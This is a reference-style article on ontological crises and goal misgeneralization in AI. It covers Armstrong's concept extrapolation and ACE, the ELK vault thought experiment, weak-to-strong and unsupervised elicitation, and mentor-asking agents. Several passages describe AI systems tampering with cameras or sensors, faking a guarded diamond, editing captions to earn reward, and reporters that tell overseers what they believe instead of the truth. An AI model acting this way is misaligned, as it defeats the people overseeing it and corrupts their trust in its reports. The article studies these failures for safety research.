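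Detection is a better case for Armstrong. A system can detect an unfamiliar situation only through the features it has, and some features work much better than others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a program that classifies skin lesions, which are red. Most detection methods were significantly better at flagging images with a foreign object, such as ink or a color chart, when the object was red than when it was green or black. The machine that sees only color is an extreme case, since no detector limited to color could detect a change in shape.

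For such a machine, learning a new concept may be the only way to discover a shift. Armstrong considers a sorter that learns to detect the metals inside the objects. It finds that every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg vanadium, but that many rubes on the wider belt contain vanadium. Its reward splinters, which reveals that it had left the training distribution in a way that neither the machine nor its trainers had detected.

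Holtman doubts that any measure of uncertainty will detect every bad situation before it does damage. Armstrong did not say that one would, and he treats detection as a matter of degree and as one part of a process he hopes to automate.

### Can every vocabulary count as fixed?

Holtman also noted that in many systems, from AIXI to most neural networks, the features never change, and all learning takes place in the numbers that represent Q. A network that could add nodes, or a system that builds its own causal diagrams, would be a more natural example of changing features. But mathematical models are flexible enough to describe any system as having fixed features, by putting all its changes into Q, and this threatens the distinction. Holtman thinks it would be harder to interpret a system described this way as having an ontological crisis, though anyone determined to do so could.

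We can easily redescribe the machine at the belt by supposing that its camera always recorded shape but its model gave shape no weight. Learning about shape then only changes some numbers in the model, and the machine moves down the table without acquiring a new feature.

Meaning and belief can trade places in a similar way. *Syntax, semantics and symbol grounding, simplified* imagines someone who has only ever seen white rabbits and uses the word "gavagai" for them. The word may mean "white rabbit". Or it may mean "rabbit", and the speaker also believes that all rabbits are white. The speaker would behave the same way in either case. The two descriptions part company when a brown rabbit appears, because a speaker for whom the word means "rabbit" will call it a gavagai and revise a belief, and the other will not. (The brown rabbit is this reference's addition.)

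Armstrong similarly concedes that his own examples can be described in more than one way. In one, an AI's reward depends on detectors that measure the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, and the AI tampers with their signal. We could say that the concept of a measured concentration has broken down, or that the concept is intact but no longer correlates with the reward. In his view, both descriptions are available because most of our labels stand for bundles of correlated features, and a label fails when those features stop being correlated. This example would usually count as a Goodhart effect, so the boundary with Goodhart effects also depends on which description we choose.

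If every change of vocabulary is also a change in probabilities, it might seem that an ontological crisis is only a distribution shift under another name. That conclusion doesn't follow, for two reasons. (The argument is this reference's own, except where it names Armstrong.)

A fixed vocabulary that covers everything is usually available only in hindsight. The programmers of 1900 could not have written a model whose features include the number of neutrons, even though we can write one today and say that they merely gave this feature no weight. Armstrong says much the same about treating every such change as ordinary updating of probabilities. This is always possible in retrospect, but the difficulty was the missing feature and what to do about it. He points out that AIXI would go from classical to quantum physics without registering anything special, because it only changes the weights of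 programs. Describing the change this way is a poor choice if the aim is to find when a goal needs attention.

A goal depends on only some of an agent's features, and redescribing the agent does not repair a broken link between the goal and those features. Suppose programmers attach a utility function to a neural network through a probe that reads the amount of diamond from one layer, and further training then reorganizes that layer. The probe now reads something else, even if we describe the network's features as the same list of activations with different probabilities. It would be more useful to ask whether the quantities the goal refers to have kept their meaning than whether the agent's features as a whole have changed.

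That test still separates the main examples. The classifier of cats and dogs uses its labels as before, and its mistakes are wrong answers to a question that remains clear. The corridor agent's utility function is not defined for the new cell. The redescription argument shows that the boundary between vocabulary and probability depends partly on how someone models the agent, so some cases could be classified either way. But the choice may still affect what the designers should do next.

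### A framework that fits everything

Armstrong places all these cases on a continuum, from whether a repainted car is still a car to changes of ontology. The question about the car has one obvious answer, but an extreme change of ontology may leave questions that have none. At one time he could connect almost every post he read on AI safety to splintering. He found this partly encouraging, but he also warned that a solution claimed for every problem solves none, and that a framework that fits everything is not necessarily a good sign.

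He also tells Filan that the mathematical formalism may be too general, and that universal properties of this sort are easy to come by in mathematics. He built it so that any change of ontology, however odd, could be stated in a common language, and he doesn't know whether it is useful except as an aid to thinking. One can easily construct examples in it where a concept carries over successfully, and others where there are too many options and a bad choice would do too much harm.

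In slides on the Topos Institute's website, Armstrong assesses a version of the formalism in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies maps between structures. He finds that changes of environment fit in well, but features are not well integrated and improvements to Q are not integrated at all, so transitions between models are not so easy to understand. In the table, the mathematics works best for a move to the right, which machine learning could already describe, and worst for a move down, which is needed to describe an ontological crisis. This is a serious limitation because the theory was supposed to unite the two.

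The continuum can be real even if the formalism is unhelpful. Armstrong's happy faces example is hard to assign to a single heading. An AI earns its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then gains the ability to change the text, and produces pictures of unsmiling people labeled "happy". We could say that the AI has learned that faces and words are separate, or that it has gained a new power and changed its own situation. Armstrong considers both descriptions good, and the AI also scores well on a proxy.

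In these cases, people specified a goal in circumstances where several things went together, and the goal has to apply where they don't. This is close to Armstrong's original suggestion about partial data, and the example of the belt with red eggs supports it. But this claim is weaker than saying the cases are the same problem, because it concerns only the question an agent faces once those things no longer go together, not how that happened or how anyone could have prevented it. It also doesn't cover every case, since a noisy but unbiased measure of quality can mislead whoever selects for high scores even if everything that used to go together still does.

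Filan asks whether work on the happy faces would reveal much about how to extend a concept like legal equality. Armstrong replies that this is a practical question, and that if he already knew the answer he would have a decent theory. Some insights have carried over so far, but his group started with images because they were easier, and a method that can separate a smile from a caption has not yet been tested on a change to a new theory of physics.

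## The guarded diamond: a case in which all four problems meet

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, introduced a thought experiment in which an AI has to protect a diamond in a vault. The AI controls the vault's devices in ways too complicated for people to follow, so they judge its plans by what a camera would show. The thought experiment combines a mismatch of concepts, a possible failure to generalize, a proxy under optimization pressure and situations that people cannot check.

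### Looking good on camera

The AI has a predictor that uses the camera's recent video and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the video that would follow. The AI searches through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video people would rate highly.

Some plans get a high rating by stopping the thief. Others replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their videos look just as good. More cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled them too.

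If the predictor forecasts an image of a diamond because somebody will tamper with the camera, its calculations must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They first consider training a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

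People can't label the answers for plans they don't understand, so they train the reporter on a weaker AI's plans, where they are confident about what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer harder questions honestly.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Suppose the predictor and the people each use a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which others. The people's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's net instead has a variable for what is at each point in space.

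One possible reporter is the direct translator, which finds where the predictor places the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. Another is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers in the first two situations below.

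| Camera shows | Diamond is really | Direct translator: "Is it there?" | Human simulator: "Is it there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | There | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond | Gone | No | Yes |
| An empty pedestal | Gone | No | No |

The training data contain no undetectable thefts, so both reporters get a perfect score. If people mislabel even a few videos, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

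In CoinRun, researchers could move the coin, but here they would need correct labels for thefts that people can't detect. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and supply the labels. This would rule out a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that reasons as well as possible with human concepts, which would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

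AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training a predictor may produce knowledge faster than any process people can follow could. As a last resort, people could adopt the best predictive model themselves. In the worst case, that model has no variable for a diamond, and people face the diamond maximizer's problem of finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model.

Penalizing complicated reporters favors the direct translator only if its dictionary is simpler than the human simulator's model of human reasoning, and the dictionary may be enormous. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The people in their example think in terms of objects, while the predictor tracks individual cells. If the objects contain ten times as many cells, the dictionary becomes about ten times as long, but the rules for how the objects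 behave grow more slowly. With large enough objects, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator.

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can find any plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

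### Removing one ingredient at a time

We can count it as a failure if the AI carries out a plan that loses the diamond while the reporter says it is safe. (The following analysis is this reference's own, except where it names a source.)

| Ingredient | How to remove it | Does the failure remain? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI and the people use different concepts | Give the predictor the people's concepts | Possibly, but it is easier to prevent |
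| The reporter generalizes wrongly | Substitute the direct translator | No |
| The search favors plans that look good on camera | Choose plans without regard to the video | Rarely, unless a thief tampers with the camera |
| The plans go beyond what people can check | Allow only plans that people understand | No |

If the predictor had a variable for "the diamond is in the vault", the direct translator could just read it. Training could still produce the human simulator, which would also fit the training data, but a penalty on complexity would now favor the translator because it would have only one variable to translate. The failure can therefore happen without a mismatch of concepts, though a mismatch makes it much harder to prevent. Christiano and colleagues likewise expect little trouble when a single neuron answers the question, although researchers might pick a neuron that represents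 "people think there is a diamond" by mistake.

With the direct translator in place, people learn of the theft and reject the plan, even though the other three ingredients remain. If the labels were correct, the human simulator is close to a case of goal misgeneralization, because it still predicts people's answers well but no longer gives true ones. If some labels were wrong, it did what its training rewarded, and the labels are at least partly at fault.

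Suppose one plan in 1,000 protects the diamond, one in 1,000 loses it but fakes it perfectly on video, and the rest visibly fail. A plan chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an undetected loss. For a plan chosen by searching for the best video, the chance is 50%, because the protecting and faking plans look equally good on video. If faking plans were nine times as common as protecting ones, it would be 90%. This is a Goodhart effect, with the video as the proxy. Christiano and colleagues hope that an honest reporter would make it safe to search as hard as before.

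If people allow only plans they understand, the two reporters agree, and it doesn't matter which of them training produced. But then the vault is safe only from thieves that people could have stopped with their own plans.

The table takes for granted that people form false beliefs about what happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, separate those beliefs from people's concepts and values. In their model, a person cares about certain features ω and gives each a value R(ω). The true value of a course of events ξ, and the person's rating of an observation o, are

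G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)

G(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

where λ is how far each feature is really present and ε is how far the person believes it is. After an undetected theft, λ is 0 for "the diamond is safe" but ε is 1. The person's values and concepts may be perfectly good.

Lang and Forré propose to model these beliefs and attribute each rating to what the person thought had happened. The AI would then learn that people value a safe diamond, rather than a video of one. Some ambiguity may remain. If people always believe the diamond is safe exactly when the alarm is silent, their ratings show only the combined value of safety and silence, much as the 200 objects on the conveyor belt showed only the combined value of red and cube. The ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

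The method needs a good model of what people believe, and a human simulator provides one. So the simulator could be useful, as long as nobody mistakes its answers for the truth.

### Two minds at one time

By this report's definition, the vault doesn't involve an ontological crisis, because the AI doesn't have to replace its ontology and "keep the diamond in the vault" remains well defined in the people's concepts. Christiano and colleagues consider the difference from de Blanc's problem mostly a matter of framing, but it has some practical consequences.

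People can answer questions about their own concepts, whereas de Blanc's agent had only two sets of matrices. But the reporter, if trained on people's answers, may learn to predict those answers instead of the truth.

An agent can make a similar mistake without a human involved. If the agent with the helium tank applies its old temperature rule to predicted readings, it acts like a human simulator, except that it simulates its former self instead of a human. The rule would still give 20°C if the agent tampered with the thermometers. The comparison with a human simulator is this report's own. Christiano and colleagues believe that de Blanc's method is vulnerable to a counterexample similar to theirs.

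The vault's AI also never changes its concepts, so there is no earlier ontology to restore. We could give it the people's ontology instead, but it would then probably predict less well.

Also, neither model has to be a more detailed version of the other. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. It should say that miasma was absent if someone poisoned the guests one by one.

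"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the ELK problem to questions with clear answers, which it calls narrow elicitation. Whether the diamond is still there has a clear answer if a thief swaps it for a fake, but not if someone replaces its atoms one by one over many years. The paper sets aside model splintering, which it describes as the other half of ontology identification. A solution to ELK could therefore leave the carbon-14 question open.

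### Experiments with weak or wrong labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The strong models sometimes outperformed the weaker ones, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), the strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors but not all.

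Harris and colleagues tested a way of learning from labels known to be faulty. During training, each prompt describes the judge who will reward the answer. After training, the prompt describes a better judge.

In one experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, so accepting a wrong answer scored higher when s was above 1. A label in the prompt indicated how suggestible the judge was, and at test time the label described a judge stricter than any in training.

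The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers (the false-positive rate), compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. Accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels. These figures are averages, and the training runs differed: six of the nine learned to respond strongly to the label, while three went on agreeing with users.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled on a scale from "strong progressive" to "strong conservative". When they asked the model for unbiased responses, an AI judge rated 64.8% as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels reduced the loss of even-handedness but didn't prevent it. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the articles, which may have affected the scores.

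This method resembles training a human simulator on purpose, with an adjustable setting for how gullible the human is. It can work if the model already knows what a careful judge would say, as with one-digit sums. But even the most careful human judge would miss a theft based on unknown physics. The model and the users also share the concept of addition, so the experiment tests wrong labels without a mismatch of concepts. (This interpretation is the reference's own.)

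*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) replaces human labels with a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The paper reports that this method matched or exceeded human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. Such a method can't copy the mistakes of human labelers, but it might still pick out what people believe rather than what is true, since a language model knows a lot about people's beliefs and those beliefs are also fairly consistent.

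Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this kind of weakness in two Llama 3.1 models. They gave each method a right and a wrong solution to the same math problem and asked which was right. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

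They also used the methods to label political statements as factually correct or not. Almost all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. The prompt specified the intended concept, but these methods found a different one that was more prominent in the model.

Another test concerned malicious computer commands, with training sets in which 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. The best method was a probe that had learned to recognize truth from easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. This is much like training the vault's reporter on easy questions. The probe scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one, where 0.5 is guessing. No other method exceeded 0.75 with these training sets.

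Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people most need these methods where they can't check the answers. Their tests didn't cover weak-to-strong training or models that deliberately interfere with the methods.

### Learning from a simplified model

Demski (2025) argues in *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* that a strong student can surpass a weak teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making further errors. He compares this to learning from a textbook full of typos. A student who considers only grammatical sentences can't predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected book would have taught.

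But a much stronger student with enough data would eventually learn to predict the typos too. The same could happen with a reporter that learned exactly when people make mistakes. Demski therefore expects weak-to-strong generalization to break down as the gap between student and teacher grows. He also notes that the original experiments worked poorly for reward models.

He suggests treating the teacher as a toy model, a simplification that is useful but wrong in detail. Physics students benefit from learning that electrons orbit the nucleus like planets, although they later have to unlearn it. Demski thinks that a theory of how to learn from toy models would be progress on ontological crises. For the diamond maximizer, the old rule for counting type-6 atoms would become evidence of what the programmers wanted, instead of a formula to preserve. (The application is this reference's own.)

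An ordinary Bayesian update on a label treats the label as certainly true. Demski proposes a softer update, called virtual evidence, that only multiplies the odds that the label is true. For example, doubling odds of 2 to 1 gives 4 to 1, which raises the probability from 67% to 80%. Soft updates alone would only delay imitation of the teacher, so he also limits the total influence of all the labels, with each new label counting for less.

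Suppose a reporter starts with odds of 10 to 1 that the labels follow the truth rather than people's beliefs, and each mislabeled video doubles the odds of the second explanation. After ten such videos, that explanation is ahead by about 100 to 1. If instead the first video multiplies the odds by 2, the second by √2, the third by the fourth root of 2 and so on, the total effect never exceeds a factor of 4. The first explanation then stays ahead by at least 2.5 to 1. (This simplified example is the reference's own.)

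The limit also restricts what the reporter can learn from correct labels, so somebody has to decide in advance how much to trust the teacher's judgment. Demski admits that he wrote the post in a hurry and left open how to measure a label's influence. He also worries that the toy model's general patterns may be wrong, and he doesn't think his proposal offers any more hope for superhuman performance or for generalization across distribution shifts.

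Ontological crises pose a further difficulty for Demski's proposal. In his formal setup, the two models share the same data, so both can represent the labels. The proposal controls how much weight the labels get, but it doesn't specify what they refer to in the new model.

### Do ambiguous cases have true answers?

*Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the ELK report, considers what would follow from solving the problem. It describes a hypothetical algorithm that learns from correct labels on a set of easy cases and produces a reporter guaranteed never to output yes when the true answer is no, and to output yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

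Because each new yes is certain to be right, we could add it to the labels and repeat the process. If we could always find another suitable predictor, the process would stop only when it had answered every case correctly. Those cases would include some so unfamiliar that people would have to revise their concepts, and how they revised them would depend on what they wanted.

The write-up gives the example of a paragliding event that distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. When an experienced foreign pilot arrived without a local license, the participants decided how to classify the pilot based on their goals. If the labels cover only objective questions, it is hard to see where the algorithm would get information about those goals. The write-up suggests, but doesn't prove, that no such algorithm can exist.

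One commenter objects that the argument assumes a true answer for every case, which for an ambiguous case means assuming somebody has already extended the concept to cover it. A reporter could instead answer the easy cases and some hard but clear ones, and say "ambiguous" for the rest. The AI could then choose plans whose outcomes are clear. Another commenter points out that the write-up starts with questions that have objective answers but draws its conclusions from questions that don't.

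The write-up's reply is that without a true answer, a guarantee of safety would have no meaning. It also argues that a reporter needs to know people's values to recognize when it should stop. In its example, surgery turns a pet dog into its mirror image. All the dog's organs look healthy, but it starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. A reporter would have to know that this change matters for the dog but not for a diamond, since a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original.

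The first part of the reply seems weak, because a guarantee could be limited to clear cases, as Christiano and colleagues intend. The dog example is a better argument, since the question "Is the dog healthy?" looks clear to someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules. People could reveal the problem by asking whether the dog could eat, but they would have to think of that question.

In a longer discussion of the same write-up, other readers object that repeating the process can't create information that the original labels lacked. The authors agree, but reply that the repetitions might just work out what those labels already imply. The main question is then how far the labels' implications extend. One reader suggests that a reporter should be less confident on cases further from the labeled ones, and the authors approve.

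Canavan and colleagues tested whether current methods can do something similar. They mixed solutions to math problems with political claims about what people ought to do, which have no agreed true answer. Some methods distinguished right from wrong solutions well, scoring above 0.8. But every method assigned about the same confidence to the political claims as to the math, so none could reliably identify ambiguous claims.

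## Which remedies carry over from one problem to another

Each remedy relies on something staying the same. Minimax regret training needs a reward that is correct even on rare levels, and penalties for straying from the original model need a region where the reward model is reliable. De Blanc's translation map depends on the goal having been right in the old ontology. A natural latent is guaranteed to carry over only if the old and new models agree about some observations. If what a remedy relies on has changed, the remedy may do nothing or make matters worse.

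Researchers have proposed other approaches that might apply to more of these problems. An agent could keep several interpretations of its goal, act cautiously or ask for help when unsure, pursue a goal about its own sensor readings, or be retrained regularly on new data.

### Several readings of one goal

Armstrong designed concept extrapolation for changes of ontology. In his AXRP interview with Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he describes it as extending a concept into a new model after the old model breaks down. For example, physicists' concept of energy changed slightly with relativity but was clearly continuous with the earlier one. Some concepts can be extended in more than one way. The everyday idea of a hot day led both to the physicist's definition of temperature and to the science of how people feel heat. An agent told to keep a room warm might have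 to choose between the two.

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, developed an algorithm for this called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) explains the version for classifiers. A network has two outputs, called heads, and both learn to predict the same labels. The network then receives new, unlabeled examples. ACE finds the examples on which the heads already disagree most and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those. It does not train them to disagree on the other new examples, which makes spurious disagreements less likely.

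To find these examples, ACE multiplies the probability that one head answers yes by the probability that the other answers no. Suppose the machine at the conveyor belt has one head that leans toward color and one that leans toward shape. For a red egg, the first head gives a 60% chance that the object is a rube and the second gives 40%, so the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For a red cube, both heads give 95%, and the product is only about 0.05. ACE therefore selects the red eggs and pushes the heads apart on them, until one head counts red objects and the other counts cubes. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

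The user has to set a lower bound on the mix rate, which is the share of new examples on which the readings differ. On the belt it is one half. If the bound is too high, ACE forces the heads to disagree about objects on which the correct readings agree.

Armstrong and colleagues adapted ACE to CoinRun. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin placed away from the right end. It moved mainly to the right, received no reward, and recorded images from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these images with the ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right end and one for reaching the coin.

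A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidates and got the coin in 65.42% of the test levels. Another agent could show a person two images, each scoring highly on a different candidate, and ask which deserved the reward. After that one answer, it trained on the chosen candidate and got the coin in 71.70% of the levels. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and the random program got it in 55.50%.

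Armstrong and colleagues emphasize that their agent's lead over the random program was more than four times the standard agent's. But their agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. They did not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so we can't tell how many of these misses came from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill.

A commenter on *alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, the post that announced the result, doubted that the problem would matter for advanced AI. They argued that any AI that can do science would notice that two goals fit its training, and would then run an experiment or ask. This assumes the AI is unsure of its goal. An agent that already wants to reach the right-hand end has no reason to investigate whether its trainers wanted something else, however good it is at science. The ACE agent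 considers both goals because its designers built it to.

### Waterbirds and the vault

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and waterbirds. In the labeled pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The labels give only the type of bird. DivDis and D-BAT are similar methods from other groups. The last column shows each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

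| Method | Type of bird | Background | Type of bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

With the higher bound, ACE recognized birds about as well as DivDis did and recognized backgrounds much better, although nobody had labeled the backgrounds. The choice of bound made a large difference. Daniels and colleagues suggest a way to estimate the bound from unlabeled data, but they call their threshold somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about some unrelated feature.

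In their main comparison on six other datasets, they used labels from the test data to decide which head stood for which concept. Such tests show whether the right reading is among the candidates, but someone still has to pick it.

Nobody outside the group seems to have published a test of ACE itself. Testing it would have been difficult for some time because the algorithm was proprietary. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* presented a tank classifier that had learned to judge pictures by their brightness, and a second hypothesis that corrected it. A reader asked for technical details and didn't know what to conclude without them. The 2025 paper gives the formulas, so others could now check the results.

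The closest independent evidence concerns DivDis and D-BAT. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that each method worked best at a particular mix rate and lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other rates. Using the second-best network design or pretraining lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Looking for more than two readings did not meaningfully improve results. ACE should be less sensitive to the mix rate because it needs only a lower bound on it. But it might be just as sensitive to the choice of network, which Daniels and colleagues did not vary within a dataset.

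Daniels and colleagues also used a benchmark called Diamond in a Vault, in which an AI sometimes tampers with the measurements meant to show whether a diamond is safe. ACE learned from trusted cases with accurate measurements and from unlabeled cases that might involve tampering. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.985 and ACE came within about 0.01 of it. Unlike ACE, the best method also used the measurements from the untrusted cases. On a second benchmark, of generated stories, ACE clearly beat two simpler methods but trailed the best one.

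ACE could select the correct reading here without human input. The AI in the benchmark never tampers when the diamond is safe, so the correct reading is the one that classifies the diamond as unsafe wherever the two disagree. Showing a person two images, as in CoinRun, would not help if the fake were perfect, because both images would show a diamond.

The tests give fairly good evidence that concept extrapolation can help with goal misgeneralization, and some evidence that it can help detect tampering. None of them involved a change of ontology, the problem it was designed for. Coins, walls, birds and backgrounds were all visible in the images, and people had words for them. An agent that discovers nuclear physics must first work out how carbon appears in the new model. After that, concept extrapolation might help with carbon-14, by finding that "all nuclei with six protons" and "only the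 stable ones" both fit the old examples. (This application is the reference's own.)

Keeping several readings of the goal would not help with regressional Goodhart, which comes from noise in the scores rather than uncertainty about what the goal means. It could help more with extremal effects, since reward models that give similar scores to ordinary responses may give different scores to strange ones. Daniels and colleagues mention that other researchers have used groups of reward models in this way.

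### Caution and requests for help

An agent that finds several readings of its goal can look for actions that fit all of them. The diamond maximizer could make its diamonds from carbon-12 alone, which would fit every reading of "carbon" considered so far. Armstrong suggests that agents should become more cautious when their reward splinters. He suggests that this is also a good time to ask for human feedback, which is too slow and expensive to request constantly.

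Other designs respond to unfamiliar situations rather than to competing readings. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) modifies AIXI so that it avoids novelty. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes they could be as low as −L, where L is large. It learns from experience that familiar behavior brings good rewards. In a new situation, that experience is a poor guide, and even a small chance of −L outweighs anything the agent could gain.

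Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent's usual plan is worth 0.8. The agent rejects a new scheme with a 99% chance of yielding 1 and a 1% chance of yielding −1,000, because that scheme is worth about −9. (The numbers in this example are this reference's own.) If even its best plan is worth −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program. It also hands over control at random to learn from the mentor, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

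Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that if an event is simple enough to describe, the agent's own planning won't cause it before a mentor has. The mentor only has to know one safe action, and need not recognize every dangerous one. But the theory requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent, like AIXI, needs too much computation to run. The protection also depends on the mentor, so if a thief attacks the vault using physics that nobody knows, handing control to a person may not save the diamond.

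*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help in situations unlike any it has experienced. It performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some errors are irreparable. The agent uses a distance between states to decide which are unfamiliar, and it assumes that what it learned in one state applies to similar ones.

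This suits distribution shift better than a change of ontology, which offers no ready-made distance between old and new states and may happen without any unusual input. (This assessment is the reference's own.)

### Detecting the unfamiliar

Holtman's warning that no measure of uncertainty will catch every bad situation is well supported even for ordinary distribution shift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine detectors that use a trained classifier's features or confidence. They trained a network to recognize airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the network's features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's training had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

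Detectors based on confidence have a different weakness, because a classifier can give low confidence to a familiar but ambiguous picture and high confidence to something absent from its training data. Li and colleagues also tried larger models, more data and several popular improvements, and concluded that none of them solves the basic problem.

They found that keeping only the features that best separated familiar pictures from a particular set of unfamiliar ones improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one set were worse for detecting others, so nobody could choose them without knowing in advance which kind of unfamiliar pictures would appear.

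Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help improves an agent's performance in CoinRun. When an agent with the usual training seemed uncertain which move to make, a second agent, trained with coins in random places, chose for it. Performance improved even when the first agent rarely asked for help.

But the agent mostly asked for help after it had run past the coin and reached the right wall. Asking at random times worked significantly better than asking when the agent was uncertain. It also worked about as well as the methods that detected unusual images, probably because some of the random requests came early enough to help.

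To see how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs directly on the test levels to decide when to request help. The one that received the raw images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The other, which received only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer, requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where a wrong jump could carry the agent over a coin.

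Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. Their test covers one late layer, and jbkjr and Langosco found a feature that responded to coins in an agent of the same kind. Both results would make sense if the network detects the coin early on and then discards the information, roughly as Hilton suggested. In any case, an agent can't use a difference to decide when to ask if that difference has disappeared by the time it decides. ACE may have succeeded in CoinRun because it went back to the images. (This explanation is the reference's own.)

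The amount of human help an agent needs depends on what it asks. Trinh and colleagues' agent asked what to do next, so each answer settled only one move. The ACE agent asked which goal was right and needed one answer for all the levels. Questions about goals take much less human effort, provided people can answer them, but the agent must already have found the alternative goals. An agent can also act cautiously instead of asking, but in CoinRun the prudent agent got fewer coins than the one that asked.

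### Goals about sensor readings

A goal about sensor readings, such as AIXI's, survives a change of ontology. In the corridor example, the programmer could have told the agent to make its sensor read "right end". The agent would then have gone to the correct cell without a translation map, whether the corridor had four cells or five.

"Stand in the second cell" is harder to express this way, since every cell between the ends gives the same reading. The programmer would have to use a sequence, such as a reading of "left end" followed by one step right. That would at least have forced the programmer to choose between counting from the left and counting from the right, which the original goal left open. (The examples are this reference's own.)

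De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy for that. For example, an agent whose goal is for its sensor to read "right end" could hold a board in front of the sensor and stay where it is. He would rather put the information directly into the utility function than in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

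So a sensor-based goal avoids an ontological crisis but is open to Goodhart effects, as in the example of the camera in the guarded diamond's vault. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent also pursues a reward signal, and it is cautious partly because of this danger, since a new way of tampering with the signal would count as novel. A correct signal doesn't prevent goal misgeneralization either, as the CoinRun agents showed.

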